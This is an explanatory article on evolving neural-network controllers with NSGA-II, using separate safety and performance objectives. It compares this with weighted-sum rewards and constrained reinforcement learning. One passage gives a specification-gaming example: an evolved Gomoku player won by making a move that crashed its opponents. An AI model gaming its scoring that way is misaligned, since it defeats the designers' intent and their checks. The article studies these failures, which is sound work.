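# Evolving controllers with NSGA-II using separate safety and performance objectives

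## Controllers, safety penalties and Pareto dominance

NSGA-II (Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II) is a search method for problems with more than one objective. It scores each candidate solution in a population on every objective separately and breeds new candidates from the better ones. A run produces a set of candidates with different trade-offs between the objectives. Researchers have used NSGA-II to train controllers, the programs that steer a car, robot or spacecraft. When the objectives are safety and task performance, the final set ranges from very cautious controllers to very effective ones, and a designer picks one.

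### Controllers and episodes

A controller is a program that repeatedly reads sensors and issues actions while a machine runs. In evolutionary work, it is usually a small neural network, made of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. Two networks with the same layout but different weights can behave quite differently. For example, one might brake at a bend where the other speeds up.

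Tutum, Abdulquddos and Miikkulainen evolved controllers for three simulated worlds in *Generalization of Agent Behavior through Explicit Representation of Context* (2020). In Flappy Ball, an extension of the game Flappy Bird, a ball has to pass through the gaps between pipes. At each time step the controller receives six numbers (the ball's height, its horizontal and vertical speeds, the distance to the nearest pipe, and the heights of the upper and lower pipes) and flaps upward, flaps forward, does both or glides. In LunarLander it receives eight numbers about a spacecraft's position and motion and fires the main and side engines. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, it receives five distances to the edges of the lane and sets the steering and throttle. The networks were small, with between 287 and 1,207 weights.

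An episode is one run of a controller in the simulator. A LunarLander episode ends when the craft crashes or comes to rest. A CARLA episode ends when the car reaches its target zone or after 20 seconds, which is 600 simulator steps of a thirtieth of a second each. A controller may do well in a single episode because that episode was easy, so Tutum and colleagues varied the physics between episodes. In Flappy Ball they changed the strength of the flaps, gravity or drag, ran every controller through 20 episodes per generation, and averaged the results.

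### Evolving the weights

The usual way to train a neural network is to compare its output with the right answer and adjust every weight to reduce the error. For a lander, nobody has a list of the correct engine settings for every height and speed. Evolution can train the controller without such a list because it needs only a score for the whole run.

Risi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in the *Introduction* to their textbook *Neuroevolution*, describe a simple way to evolve a network's weights. The algorithm starts with 100 sets of random weights, runs the network with each set, scores it on the task, and keeps the best 20. It then makes 80 new sets from those 20 by crossover, which picks weights at random from two or more parents, and by mutation, which changes a weight at random. This brings the population back to 100, and the cycle, called a generation, repeats. Reinforcement learning,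 the better-known way to train by trial and error, also needs no list of right answers, but Risi and colleagues argue that it mostly improves one solution at a time and so gets stuck more easily than a population spread over many regions of the search space.

Tutum and colleagues fixed the layout of their networks and let evolution change only the weights. They used 96 controllers per generation (48 in CARLA, which is slow to run) and set a limit of 2,500 generations. Each generation in Flappy Ball took 1,920 episodes.

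Because selection depends only on the score, it favours anything that raises the score, including behaviour the designer never had in mind. A later chapter of the same textbook, *Neuroevolution of Behavior*, gives several examples. Some are welcome: a simulated racing car took curves on a wider line, which is longer but allows more speed, and a robot arm with a dead main motor used momentum to swing itself round. A less welcome example comes from a tournament of Gomoku, a board game in which five in a row wins. An evolved player made a move so far away that the opposing programs ran out of memory enlarging their boards to include it. They crashed and the evolved player won, because the score rewarded winning and did not penalise this way of doing it. Similarly, a car controller evolved only to arrive quickly is not penalised for damage from hitting the kerb if the score omits that damage.

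The safety penalty counts a controller's unsafe events or weights them by severity, so lower is better. A controller with no collisions might have a penalty of 0. Performance is measured separately, and a convenient measure is the task shortfall, the amount of the task left undone, because lower is better there too. A car that covers 80 of the 100 metres to its target has a shortfall of 20.

A designer with two numbers per controller can still merge them into a scalarised reward, a single score that is usually a weighted sum:

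reward = −(w₁ × safety penalty + w₂ × task shortfall)

The factors w₁ and w₂ are used in scoring and are separate from the network's weights. They set, before the search begins, how much shortfall is equivalent to one unit of penalty. Trianni and López-Ibáñez (2015), in *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, describe this as the classical approach in their field and call the weighting "somewhat arbitrary". NSGA-II compares controllers by dominance, so it doesn't need w₁ and w₂.

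### Dominance and the Pareto front

One controller dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Fonseca and Fleming (1995), in *An Overview of Evolutionary Algorithms in Multiobjective Optimization*, define this formally for objectives to be minimized. A candidate with scores v₁, …, vₙ dominates one with scores u₁, …, uₙ if vᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i and vᵢ < uᵢ for some i. The engineering textbook chapter *Multiobjective Optimization* instead requires the dominating design to be superior in all objectives. The two definitions differ only when there are ties, but ties are common in safety scores, where many controllers may share a penalty of exactly 0. A controller that finishes the task without a collision would dominate a collision-free controller that achieves nothing under Fonseca and Fleming's definition, but not under the stricter one.

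Eight controllers with invented scores show how the comparison works. Each has a safety penalty and a performance shortfall, and lower is better for both. A shortfall of 100 means the controller has done none of the task.

| Controller | Safety penalty | Task shortfall | Controllers that dominate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (stands still) | 0 | 100 | none |
| B | 5 | 60 | none |
| C | 15 | 45 | none |
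| D | 30 | 20 | none |
| E | 60 | 5 | none |
| F | 20 | 65 | B, C |
| G | 40 | 40 | D |
| H | 70 | 50 | C, D, E, G |

B dominates F because it has a lower penalty (5 against 20) and a lower shortfall (60 against 65). C also dominates F, D dominates G, and C, D, E and G all dominate H.

None of the other five controllers, A to E, is dominated. No other controller has a shortfall as low as E's 5. Only E has a shortfall at or below D's 20, but its penalty is twice D's. D, E and G have shortfalls at or below C's 45, but their penalties are 30, 60 and 40, compared with C's 15. Five other controllers have shortfalls at or below B's 60, but all of them have penalties above B's 5. No other controller has a penalty as low as A's 0.

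A, B, C, D and E therefore form the Pareto front of this group, meaning the controllers that no other controller dominates. Each step from A to E reduces the shortfall but increases the penalty. Moving from A to B cuts the shortfall by 40 points and adds 5 points of penalty, while moving from D to E cuts it by only 15 points and adds 30 points of penalty. A scalarised reward with equal weights would have returned only D, whose two scores add up to 50, the lowest total in the table.

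Dominance settles only seven of the 28 pairs among the eight controllers. For instance, D is on the front and F is not, but D does not dominate F because D has the higher safety penalty. A stands still and has a perfect safety score, so only an equally safe controller that gets something done can dominate it. Until the search finds one, A stays on the front with the same rank as D.

The front also depends on which candidates are compared. A ninth controller with scores of (4, 55) would dominate B and replace it on the front. Ideally the comparison would include every possible candidate, which is feasible in very simple problems. Srinivas and Deb's *Multiobjective Optimization Using Nondominated Sorting in Genetic Algorithms* gives an example with a single variable x and two quantities to minimise, x² and (x − 2)². The first is smallest at x = 0 and the second at x = 2. The exact front is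 the whole range from 0 to 2, because no other value dominates any x in it. By contrast, x = 3, with scores of 9 and 1, is dominated by x = 2, with scores of 4 and 0. With 1,207 variables and a simulator instead of a formula, the exact front can't be calculated this way. Trianni and López-Ibáñez say that finding the actual front is typically infeasible in evolutionary robotics, so in practice "the Pareto front" means the best approximation that the search found.

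### Origins and order of the procedure

Srinivas and Deb trace evolution with several objectives to a suggestion that Rosenberg made in 1967 but did not simulate. Schaffer built the first practical algorithm in the mid-1980s, but its population tended to split into specialists in one objective or another, and in 1989 Goldberg proposed ranking candidates by dominance. Three algorithms from 1993 to 1995 were based on this proposal: Fonseca and Fleming's MOGA, from *Genetic Algorithms for Multiobjective Optimization*, Srinivas and Deb's NSGA, and the NPGA of Horn and colleagues. In *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002) reworked NSGA into NSGA-II, which sorts faster, lets good parents survive alongside their offspring, and no longer needs a hand-set parameter to keep the population varied. Controllers were an early application. They were the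 subject of Fonseca's 1995 doctoral thesis, *Multiobjective genetic algorithms with application to control engineering problems*, and a year later *Multiobjective gas turbine engine controller design using genetic algorithms* applied the same family of methods to an engine with a multivariable control system. Robot controllers followed, and Furman's review in *Multi-Robot Systems, Complexity and Multi-Objective Neuroevolution in Evolutionary Robotics* lists NSGA-II combined with evolved neural networks among the state-of-the-art methods of evolutionary robotics. In 2020 Tutum and colleagues ran NSGA-II with one safety objective and one performance objective in each of their three simulators, although their main question was whether a network with a separate module for context copes better with physics outside its training.

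The procedure has five steps, and the first three repeat in every generation.

1. Run each controller through its episodes and record its safety penalty and its task shortfall.
2. Rank the controllers by dominance, prefer those in thinly populated parts of a front, and breed the next generation from the winners.
3. Apply a performance floor, a minimum level of task performance, so that controllers like A cannot win by doing nothing.
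4. End the search when the stopping rule is met, for example when some controller is both safe enough and good enough at the task.
5. Choose one controller from the final front.

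## How the safety and performance scores are defined and measured

In the 2021 version of their paper, Tutum and colleagues gave every controller one safety score and one performance score, and chose different measurements for each task.

| Task | Safety score | Performance score |
|---|---|---|
| Flappy Ball | number of collisions (lower is better) | number of pipes passed (higher is better) |
| LunarLander | total reward (higher is better) | landing time (lower is better) |
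| CARLA | distance from the lane centre plus steering changes, summed over the episode (lower is better) | distance from the target at the end (lower is better) |

Two of these scores improve as they rise. Reversing their signs turns them into a penalty or a shortfall, where lower is better. For example, a lander with a reward of 210 has a safety penalty of −210, which is better than the −150 of a lander with a reward of 150. Negative values work like any others because dominance depends only on which of two scores is lower.

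### Flappy Ball

The safety penalty in Flappy Ball is the number of collisions of any type. The game's own reward adds 1 point for each pipe passed, subtracts 1 for each time step in which the ball crashes into a pipe, and subtracts 5 for a crash into the ceiling or the ground. The safety penalty does not use these weights, so hitting the ground counts the same as hitting a pipe.

The paper's text lists collisions as the first score and pipes as the second, but its pseudocode reverses them, comparing the first score with a minimum number of pipes and the second with a maximum number of hits. The order makes no difference to NSGA-II, provided that each objective is improved in the right direction. But if someone rebuilding the experiment stored collisions first and then applied the pseudocode's test, the program would stop as soon as it found a controller with many collisions and few pipes.

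### LunarLander

The safety score in LunarLander is the game's built-in total reward. Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, the documentation for a newer version of the task, lists its components. The reward rises as the craft gets closer to the landing pad and slows down, and falls as the craft tilts. Each leg touching the ground adds 10 points. Each frame of firing subtracts 0.3 points for the main engine and 0.03 for a side engine. A crash subtracts 100 points, and coming to rest adds 100. An episode counts as solved at 200 points.

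Much of the safety score measures how well the craft does the task. In the older documentation, Gym's *Lunar Lander*, the trip from the top of the screen to the pad is worth about 100 to 140 points. Suppose a craft earns 120 points for the trip, 100 for coming to rest and 20 for its two legs, and fires its main engine for 100 frames. It scores 120 + 100 + 20 − 30 = 210. A second craft that lands just as gently but fires its main engine for 300 frames scores 150. Their safety scores differ by 60 points because of fuel, even though neither crashed.

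A craft that crashes can get a higher score on the study's safety measure than one that doesn't. A craft that hovers near its starting point until Gymnasium's limit of 1,000 steps, firing the main engine half the time, would lose 150 points on fuel and gain almost nothing, so it would end near −150. A craft that crashes after earning 60 points on its way down would lose 20 on fuel and 100 for the crash, for a total of −60.

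The performance score has a related problem. If landing time is the length of the episode, a craft that falls quickly and crashes gets an excellent time and could stay on the Pareto front as the fastest in the population.

MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander-Continuous*, a later version of the task, makes safety and performance easier to separate because it reports four scores: −100 for a crash or +100 for a landing, a shaping score that guides the craft during flight, main-engine fuel, and side-engine fuel. A designer could use only the crash penalty for safety and count the landing bonus and fuel toward performance.

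### CARLA

In CARLA the performance score is the straight-line distance between the car and the target zone when the episode ends. The safety penalty is a sum over time steps:

f₀ = Σ ( d(t) + λ · |s(t) − s(t − 1)| ), for t = 1 to T

- t is the number of the time step, at 30 steps per second.
- T is the last step of the episode, at most 600.
- d(t) is the car's distance from the centre of the lane at step t.
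- s(t) is the steering output at step t, a number between −1 and 1.
- |s(t) − s(t − 1)| is the size of the change in steering since the previous step, whatever its direction.
- λ is a fixed weight, which Tutum and colleagues set to 5.5.

The second part of the sum measures what the study calls wobbliness. Here are four invented steps, with distances in metres and the steering starting at 0:

| Step | d(t) | s(t) | Change in steering | 5.5 × change | Added to penalty |
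|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The penalty after four steps is 2.95. Only 0.75 of it comes from the car's position, and the other 2.20 comes from steering.

The factor 5.5 weights steering changes against distance from the lane centre, as a scalarised reward would, but inside one of the objectives. For example, a car that drives smoothly for 600 steps at 1 metre from the lane centre gets a penalty of 600. A second car stays about 0.1 metres from the centre but changes its steering by 0.2 at every step. Its penalty is 60 for distance plus 5.5 × 120 = 660 for steering, or 720 in total, so the first car counts as safer. With a factor of 4, the second car's penalty would be 540 and the order would reverse. NSGA-II receives only the total,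 so a designer can't see this trade-off between distance and steering on the front.

The two parts of the safety score can vary separately. In the study's tests, one network beat a second mainly on lane distance and a third mainly on wobbliness. Making wobbliness a third objective would remove the hidden weight between the two parts. In the 2020 version of the paper, Tutum and colleagues avoided this weight by measuring safety only by the deviation from the lane centre.

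The penalty is a sum, so it also depends on how long the car drives. A car that averages 0.5 metres from the centre and never moves its steering collects 300 points in 20 seconds, but only 150 if it reaches the target in 10. Arriving sooner therefore improves the safety score too. The formula also has no term for collisions. Leaving the lane by 5 metres for one second adds 150 points, the same as driving 0.25 metres off centre for the whole 20 seconds.

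### Sampling the episodes

Tutum and colleagues vary one physical parameter at a time and hold the others at their usual values. They draw each value uniformly at random from the permitted range.

| Task | Parameters varied | Range | Episodes per controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flappy Ball | upward flap, forward flap, gravity, drag | ±20% | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| LunarLander | main engine, side engines, mass | ±10% | 3 × 5 = 15 |
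| CARLA | steering curve, torque curve | ±15% | 2 × 6 = 12 |

Gravity in Flappy Ball is usually 1.0, so five episodes use values between 0.8 and 1.2. The two CARLA curves are physics properties of the simulated car, like its mass and drag. Users can set each curve as a list of points, as described in CARLA's *How to control vehicle physics*. The study scales the curves up or down, so the same steering output turns the car more in some episodes than in others.

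Each controller's safety and performance scores are averages over all its episodes. Every controller in a generation is tested on the same set of physics parameter values, so none scores higher because its physics was easier. Each generation uses a new set. A controller that survives for several generations should be tested again on each new set, because otherwise it keeps any high score it got from an easy set.

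Varying one parameter at a time keeps the number of episodes low, but it means controllers are never tested with weak gravity and a strong flap together during training. Each makes the ball go higher than usual, and a controller that can handle either one alone might fail when both occur. Even with this limited sampling, testing 48 controllers in CARLA for 12 episodes of up to 20 seconds each takes up to 3.2 hours of simulated driving per generation.

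### Averages and rare disasters

The mean number of collisions per episode can hide a rare episode with many collisions. If one Flappy Ball controller has one collision in each of its 20 episodes, and another has none in the first 19 and 20 in the last, both have a mean of 1, and NSGA-II would treat them as equally safe.

A designer could use the worst episode instead, which gives penalties of 1 and 20. This separates the two controllers, but the score depends on a single episode and may jump when the next generation runs under new physics. A tail average, which statisticians call the conditional value at risk, is a compromise that takes the mean of only the worst episodes, say the worst tenth. With 20 episodes, the worst tenth is two episodes, so the penalties are 1 for the first controller and (20 + 0) / 2 = 10 for the second.

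All three methods fail if the disaster never occurs in the sampled episodes. A controller that has a serious accident in one episode out of 100 has an 82 per cent chance (0.99²⁰) of getting through 20 episodes without one. A 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one accident would require about 300 episodes per controller, 15 times as many as Flappy Ball uses. Drawing new episodes each generation helps, because a controller that survives ten generations of 20 episodes each has only a 13 per cent chance of avoiding the accident throughout.

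Small samples are also a problem on real hardware. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that researchers typically compare robot controllers on only 20 to 30 real trials, too few for statistically significant conclusions. In simulation, testing two controllers on the same episodes makes the comparison fairer, but doesn't reveal a failure that none of those episodes triggers.

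### Why scoring needs a simulator

A controller usually gets a bad safety score only after it has done something unsafe. For this reason, Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, distinguish safety constraints from ordinary feasibility constraints. Testing a design that breaks a safety constraint can destroy equipment or kill someone, whereas testing one that breaks a feasibility constraint has no serious consequences. Often the only way to learn that a design breaks a safety constraint is to test it. They suggest that few people have applied evolutionary algorithms to such problems because mutation and crossover involve a lot of chance, and a plain evolutionary algorithm makes no prediction about a new candidate before running it. If run on real roads, the first generation of the CARLA experiment would have 48 networks with random weights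 each drive a car 12 times.

Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, discusses safe exploration, the problem of avoiding harm during training, and argues that a correct score does not solve it. A cleaning robot may lose points for breaking a vase, but it has to break one during training before it can learn from the penalty. Starting from a safe controller doesn't guarantee safety either, because its mutations may be unsafe. In some robot tasks, most mutations lead to degenerate and possibly damaging behaviour. Lehman suspects that safe exploration may be impossible without human oversight, since someone has to supply a model of what counts as a catastrophe, label the unsafe situations in advance, or step in during the run.

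An alternative is to screen candidates before running them. Violation avoidance, a method from 2009, finds the tested candidate most similar to each new one. If that neighbour was unsafe, the algorithm rejects the new candidate and breeds another. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2022), in *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?*, compared this method with an unscreened evolutionary algorithm and four methods based on Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that estimate both the value of an untested candidate and the uncertainty of that estimate. The more cautious of these four methods also assume a limit on how quickly safety can change with the distance between candidates. Suppose a tested candidate has a safety value of at least 10, the value can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, and the minimum safe value is 5. A new candidate 2 units away must have a safety value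 of at least 6, so it is safe to try. A candidate 3 units away is only guaranteed a value of 4, so the algorithm won't try it.

The comparison used two test functions with two variables each and allowed 100 evaluations per run. Screening usually reduced unsafe evaluations only slightly, and the evolutionary methods generally made more unsafe evaluations than the Gaussian-process methods. When a single unsafe evaluation ended the run, the screened algorithm did far worse on the harder function because its first failure came early. Kim and colleagues conclude that evolutionary algorithms are not safe optimisers in general but could become safe with better screening. Controllers are a much harder case because they have hundreds of weights or more, instead of two variables.

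Researchers therefore mostly evolve controllers in simulation, where a crash wastes only computing time. Lehman warns that a simulator may leave out the rare situations that matter most for safety, and that conditions can change after deployment. Simulated worlds in evolutionary robotics also tend to contain little besides what the task requires. A robot in an enclosure with only walls and a light switch can't break anything valuable, so a safety penalty of 0 there is weak evidence that the robot would be safe in an office full of people. The CARLA score likewise has no term for pedestrians or other cars.

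Simulators contain errors as well. Gymnasium's documentation reports that the side thrusters in LunarLander change position as the craft rotates, producing a turning force that depends on its orientation. Evolution will adapt a controller to that force as readily as to gravity. Varying the physics between episodes makes a controller less dependent on exact values, but only for the parameters the designer thought to vary.

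Newer simulators learn from video. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a video model to predict what a two-armed robot's cameras would show after each movement (*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, 2025). They compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight controllers. The model ranked the controllers accurately on familiar tasks, although its predicted success rates were too low. They also used it to look for unsafe behaviour in edited scenes. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand, and the real robot did the same when the researchers rebuilt the scene with props. The simulator was limited to 8-second episodes, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

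Accurate rankings would suit NSGA-II well, because dominance depends only on the order of the scores. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) finds that predicted success rates don't always match real ones, but the rankings are useful. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between simulated and real scores. However, these results mostly concern task success, and the controllers had not evolved inside the simulator. Evolution tests thousands of candidates and keeps any that benefit from the simulator's mistakes, so the rankings could become less reliable as the search goes on.

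A small number of real trials can correct some of the error in simulated scores. Badithela and colleagues run a controller many times in simulation, repeat a random selection of those runs on hardware, and use the average difference to adjust the simulated result. For example, a controller might succeed in 80 per cent of its simulated runs. In the 40 runs repeated on hardware, it succeeds 30 times in simulation but only 24 times on the real robot, a difference of 15 percentage points. The corrected estimate is therefore 65 per cent, and the method also gives an uncertainty range. In their experiments, it needed 20 to 25 per cent fewer hardware trials to reach a similar level of certainty. However, the method estimates average performance, so it can miss rare disasters, and each real trial still exposes the robot to whatever the controller does.

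## Why the two scores are kept apart instead of added into one reward

In a scalarised reward, only the ratio of the two weights affects which controller wins, so a single weight w between 0 and 1 is enough:

score = w × safety penalty + (1 − w) × task shortfall

Adding the two scores requires a weight w on the safety score, and the search then looks for the controller with the lowest total. A larger w makes safety count for more relative to the task. Any single-objective method can run this search, but some good controllers don't have the lowest total at any value of w.

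### The controller that no weight selects

The eight invented controllers from the first section include one of these. D, for instance, has a penalty of 30 and a shortfall of 20, so it scores 30w + 20(1 − w) = 20 + 10w. The five controllers on the Pareto front score as follows:

| Controller | Penalty | Shortfall | Score | Wins when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (stands still) | 0 | 100 | 100 − 100w | above 8/9 |
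| B | 5 | 60 | 60 − 55w | between 8/13 and 8/9 |
| C | 15 | 45 | 45 − 30w | never |
| D | 30 | 20 | 20 + 10w | between 1/3 and 8/13 |
| E | 60 | 5 | 5 + 55w | below 1/3 |

F, G and H never win, because any controller that dominates them also has a lower score.

Setting two scores equal gives the boundaries. E and D tie when 5 + 55w = 20 + 10w, so w = 15/45 = 1/3. D and B tie at w = 40/65 = 8/13, or about 0.62, and B and A tie at w = 40/45 = 8/9, or about 0.89. No weight gives C the highest score, because C beats B only if w is below 0.6 and beats D only if w is above 0.625.

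C is still a sensible choice for a designer who can accept a penalty of up to 20, because it leaves 45 points of the task undone and B leaves 60. C loses because the next move, to D, saves more shortfall for each added point of penalty. Moving from B to C adds 10 points of penalty and saves 15 points of shortfall, or 1.5 per point. Moving from C to D adds 15 and saves 25, or about 1.67 per point. Any weight that makes the move to C worthwhile therefore makes the move to D worthwhile too, so the winner changes directly from B to D.

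A graph of shortfall against penalty shows the same thing. At C's penalty of 15, a straight line from B to D passes through a shortfall of 44. C's shortfall is 45, so it lies just above the line, in a shallow dent in the front. With a shortfall of 43, C would lie below the line and would win for w between about 0.61 and 0.63. A front without dents is called convex. In *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, Das and Dennis (1997) argue geometrically that weighted sums reach every part of a front only if it is convex, which they describe as already well known. Athan and Papalambros (1996) gave a similar warning in *A note on weighted criteria methods for compromise solutions in multi-objective optimization*.

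Repeating the search with many weights doesn't help. Eleven searches, with w going from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, would return E four times, D three times, and A and B twice each. The method in *Adaptive weighted-sum method for bi-objective optimization* reduces this repetition by concentrating on unexplored parts of the front.

A designer can't check in advance whether the Pareto front for a neural network has non-convex regions. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, studied multi-objective reinforcement learning in simulated environments with discrete actions and observations, and report that it is often difficult to approximate the front accurately with scalarisation functions.

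The Chebyshev score can select C while still giving each controller a single number. It is the larger of the two weighted values, w × penalty and (1 − w) × shortfall. At w = 0.7, B scores 18 (the larger of 3.5 and 18), C scores 13.5 and D scores 21, so C wins. C wins for every w between 0.6 and 0.8, and each of the other four controllers on the front wins for its own range of w. Athan and Papalambros consider a broader family of non-linear weightings that can also select controllers in dents in the front. Such a score is preferable to a front when the designer already knows how to trade safety against performance and wants only one controller. However, the designer still has to choose w before the search, and can work out that C needs a value between 0.6 and 0.8 only after finding the five controllers.

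### Tuning the penalty

In reinforcement learning, designers often subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every unsafe step. The size of this penalty is hard to choose, as Grbic and Risi (2020) describe in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*. If it is too small, the agent learns unsafe actions, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

The paper's task shows how a large penalty can discourage movement. An agent starts in the centre of a square with four hazard zones and has to find a goal about 0.64 units away. Its reward at each step is minus its distance from the goal, minus another 10 points if it is in a hazard zone. An episode lasts at most 20 steps, so an agent that stands still loses about 12.7 points. Two steps in a hazard zone reduce the reward by 20. An agent that hasn't yet learned to go round the hazards therefore gets a higher reward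 by standing still than by reaching the goal on a route with two hazardous steps. Similarly, A ranks first among the eight controllers once w is above 8/9.

A year later, Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, used two networks. One learns the task, and the other, the instinct network, overrides it near hazards. They trained the instinct network with this reward at each step:

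reward = (1 − h × H) × m × r × D

- h is 1 if the agent is in a hazard zone and 0 otherwise.
- m, between 0 and 1, is the share of control that the instinct network leaves to the other network.
- r is the agent's progress towards the goal since the previous step.
- H and D are constants.

Grbic and Risi searched for good values of the two constants and chose H = 100 and D = 15. If m is 1 and the agent moves 0.01 units closer to the goal, the reward is 0.15 outside a hazard zone and −14.85 inside one, so one hazardous step cancels 99 safe ones. Changing D would not alter this ratio, because D multiplies the whole reward. Taken literally, the formula also rewards an agent for moving away from the goal inside a hazard zone. If it moves 0.01 units away, r is negative, and the two negative factors multiply to a reward of +14.85. A separate count of hazardous steps would avoid this, because the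 count would not depend on progress towards the goal.

Grbic and Risi tuned an ordinary penalty for each of their two test tasks. The best value was 1 point per hazardous step when the agent had to press buttons and 10 points when it had to push a box, even though the robot and simulator were the same. A penalty that works for one task may therefore be a poor guide to the next. Grbic and Risi list a predictable trade-off between safety and performance as future work.

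Ray, Achiam and Amodei explain in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) why this tuning takes repeated training. A designer cannot check before training which penalty weight will give the desired level of safety, so the designer has to pick a weight, train an agent, see how safe it is and try again. Ray and colleagues also expect separate safety measures to be easier to reuse, because a penalty for hitting a person matters whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product may be of little use for another.

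### Setting a limit on the penalty

Ray and colleagues recommend constrained reinforcement learning, in which the agent maximises its task reward while keeping its average penalty below a limit. The designer chooses the limit, and the algorithm adjusts the weight. In the common Lagrangian method, the agent maximises

task reward − λ × (penalty − limit)

where λ is the penalty weight. During training, λ rises while the penalty is above the limit and falls while it is below.

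Suppose the penalty limit is 20 and the method can choose only from the eight example controllers. With λ = 0, only the task counts, so the method selects E. E's penalty of 60 is too high, so λ rises. Above λ = 0.5 the method selects D, whose penalty of 30 is still too high. Above λ = 1.6 it selects B, whose penalty of 5 is below the limit, so λ falls and it selects D again. The method alternates between B and D and never selects C, because it still minimises a weighted sum at each step.

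Mixing B and D would satisfy the limit on average. An agent that used D in 60 per cent of episodes and B in the rest would have an average penalty of 20 and an average shortfall of 36, compared with C's 45. But its penalty would be 30 whenever it used D, so C is the better choice if the limit applies to every episode.

Ray and colleagues tested limits on 18 simulated robot tasks. The results below are relative to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm without a limit. TRPO is another such algorithm, and CPO is a constrained version of TRPO that recalculates the penalty weight at each update.

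| Method | Task reward | Penalty above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrangian limit | 0.24 | 0.026 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian limit | 0.33 | 0.018 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The Lagrangian methods removed over 97 per cent of the excess penalty but kept only a quarter to a third of the task reward. A designer with one of these agents can't tell whether a slightly looser limit would have allowed a much higher reward, but a Pareto front would show this.

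A limit of zero is particularly hard to meet. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) found that agents trained under this limit still committed violations, both with CPO and with PPO using a Lagrangian limit. A limit of −1, which no agent can meet, brought CPO to zero violations but greatly reduced its task reward, and it did not help the Lagrangian method. *AutoCost* then evolved an additional penalty function. The search started with 50 random candidates, trained two agents with each, kept the 10 per cent that led to the fewest violations, and mutated them. The seven stages shown amount to about 700 training runs. Agents trained with the evolved penalty had no violations in any test environment and performed about as well on the task as the baselines.

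Limits are better than a front when the designer knows how much risk is acceptable, such as when a regulation specifies it. Ray and colleagues also argue that safety usually has a saturation point, beyond which a lower penalty makes no meaningful difference, and that multi-objective methods have no standard way to represent this point. For example, a controller with a penalty of 4.9 and a shortfall of 95 would stay on the front beside B because its penalty is 0.1 lower. Designers can build limits into NSGA-II to prevent this.

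Critics of constrained reinforcement learning object that someone still has to write the penalty function, and a mistake in it can produce an unsafe agent. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest learning the penalty from human data. The objection applies equally to NSGA-II, which can only reduce the penalty as defined.

A method can also combine limits with several objectives. *Safe and Balanced* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2025) sets limits on safety costs and pursues several task objectives within them. When the agent meets every limit, the algorithm looks for an update that improves the task objectives together. Otherwise, it reduces a cost that is over its limit. In simulated robot tasks, the algorithm balanced reward and safety better than two earlier methods.

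Gu and colleagues note that weighted sums can be competitive but may fall short when safety limits are critical. They also describe a problem that remains even with exactly the right weights. Reinforcement learning adjusts a network in the direction that most improves the reward, so if two objectives require opposite adjustments, or one has much larger values, the combined adjustment can harm one of them. NSGA-II doesn't adjust networks this way, so this argument for separate objectives does not directly apply to it.

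### Controllers that take the weights as an input

A single controller can sometimes offer several trade-offs if it receives the objective weights as inputs. Mason and Hauert (2023), in *Evolving Multi-Objective Neural Network Controllers for Robot Swarms*, evolved a small network of this kind with two objectives, staying near the centre of an arena and moving fast. It has six inputs (four distance sensors and the two weights), five hidden units and two outputs for turning and speed. Each candidate ran for 30 simulated seconds at each of three settings: all weight on the centre, all on speed, and half on each. Its fitness was the total over the three runs.

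The evolved network changed its behaviour with the weights given to speed and to the centre. The robots drove in large circles when all the weight was on speed, went to the centre and stayed there when all of it was on the centre, and drove in smaller circles near the centre when the weights were equal. Mason and Hauert contrast this with NSGA-II, which evolves a separate set of network weights for each trade-off.

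Such a controller is useful when priorities change during operation, because an operator can change a setting instead of loading another network. But the fitness at each setting is still a weighted sum, so no setting rewards behaviour like C's. Safety testing also has to cover every setting an operator could choose. When Mason and Hauert moved their controller to a more realistic simulator and set it to maximise speed, robots collided, overturned and got stuck until the researchers lowered the maximum wheel speed.

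The weights can also evolve alongside the solutions. Sipper, Moore and Urbanowicz, in *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)* (2019), kept one population of 500 solutions and another of 150 weightings. Each solution received the best score that any weighting gave it, and selection among the weightings favoured those that differed most from the others. For controllers, the extra weightings would add very little computation, because all 150 would combine the same two scores from a single set of simulated episodes.

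Sipper and colleagues tested the method on four standard mathematical problems with known fronts. It came closer to the true front than the best results in two recent studies on three of them, but was about eight times further away on the fourth. One of the three has a front curved so that a weighted sum can select only its two ends. The method probably found the middle because it stores every non-dominated solution it finds, including those that no weighting prefers. Dominance therefore still determines the final set, although the method doesn't use it for breeding. The method could suit a designer who has a single-objective algorithm and wants a range of trade-offs from it, but Sipper and colleagues call their results preliminary and didn't test controllers or examine how much computation the method needs.

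### Diversity and local optima

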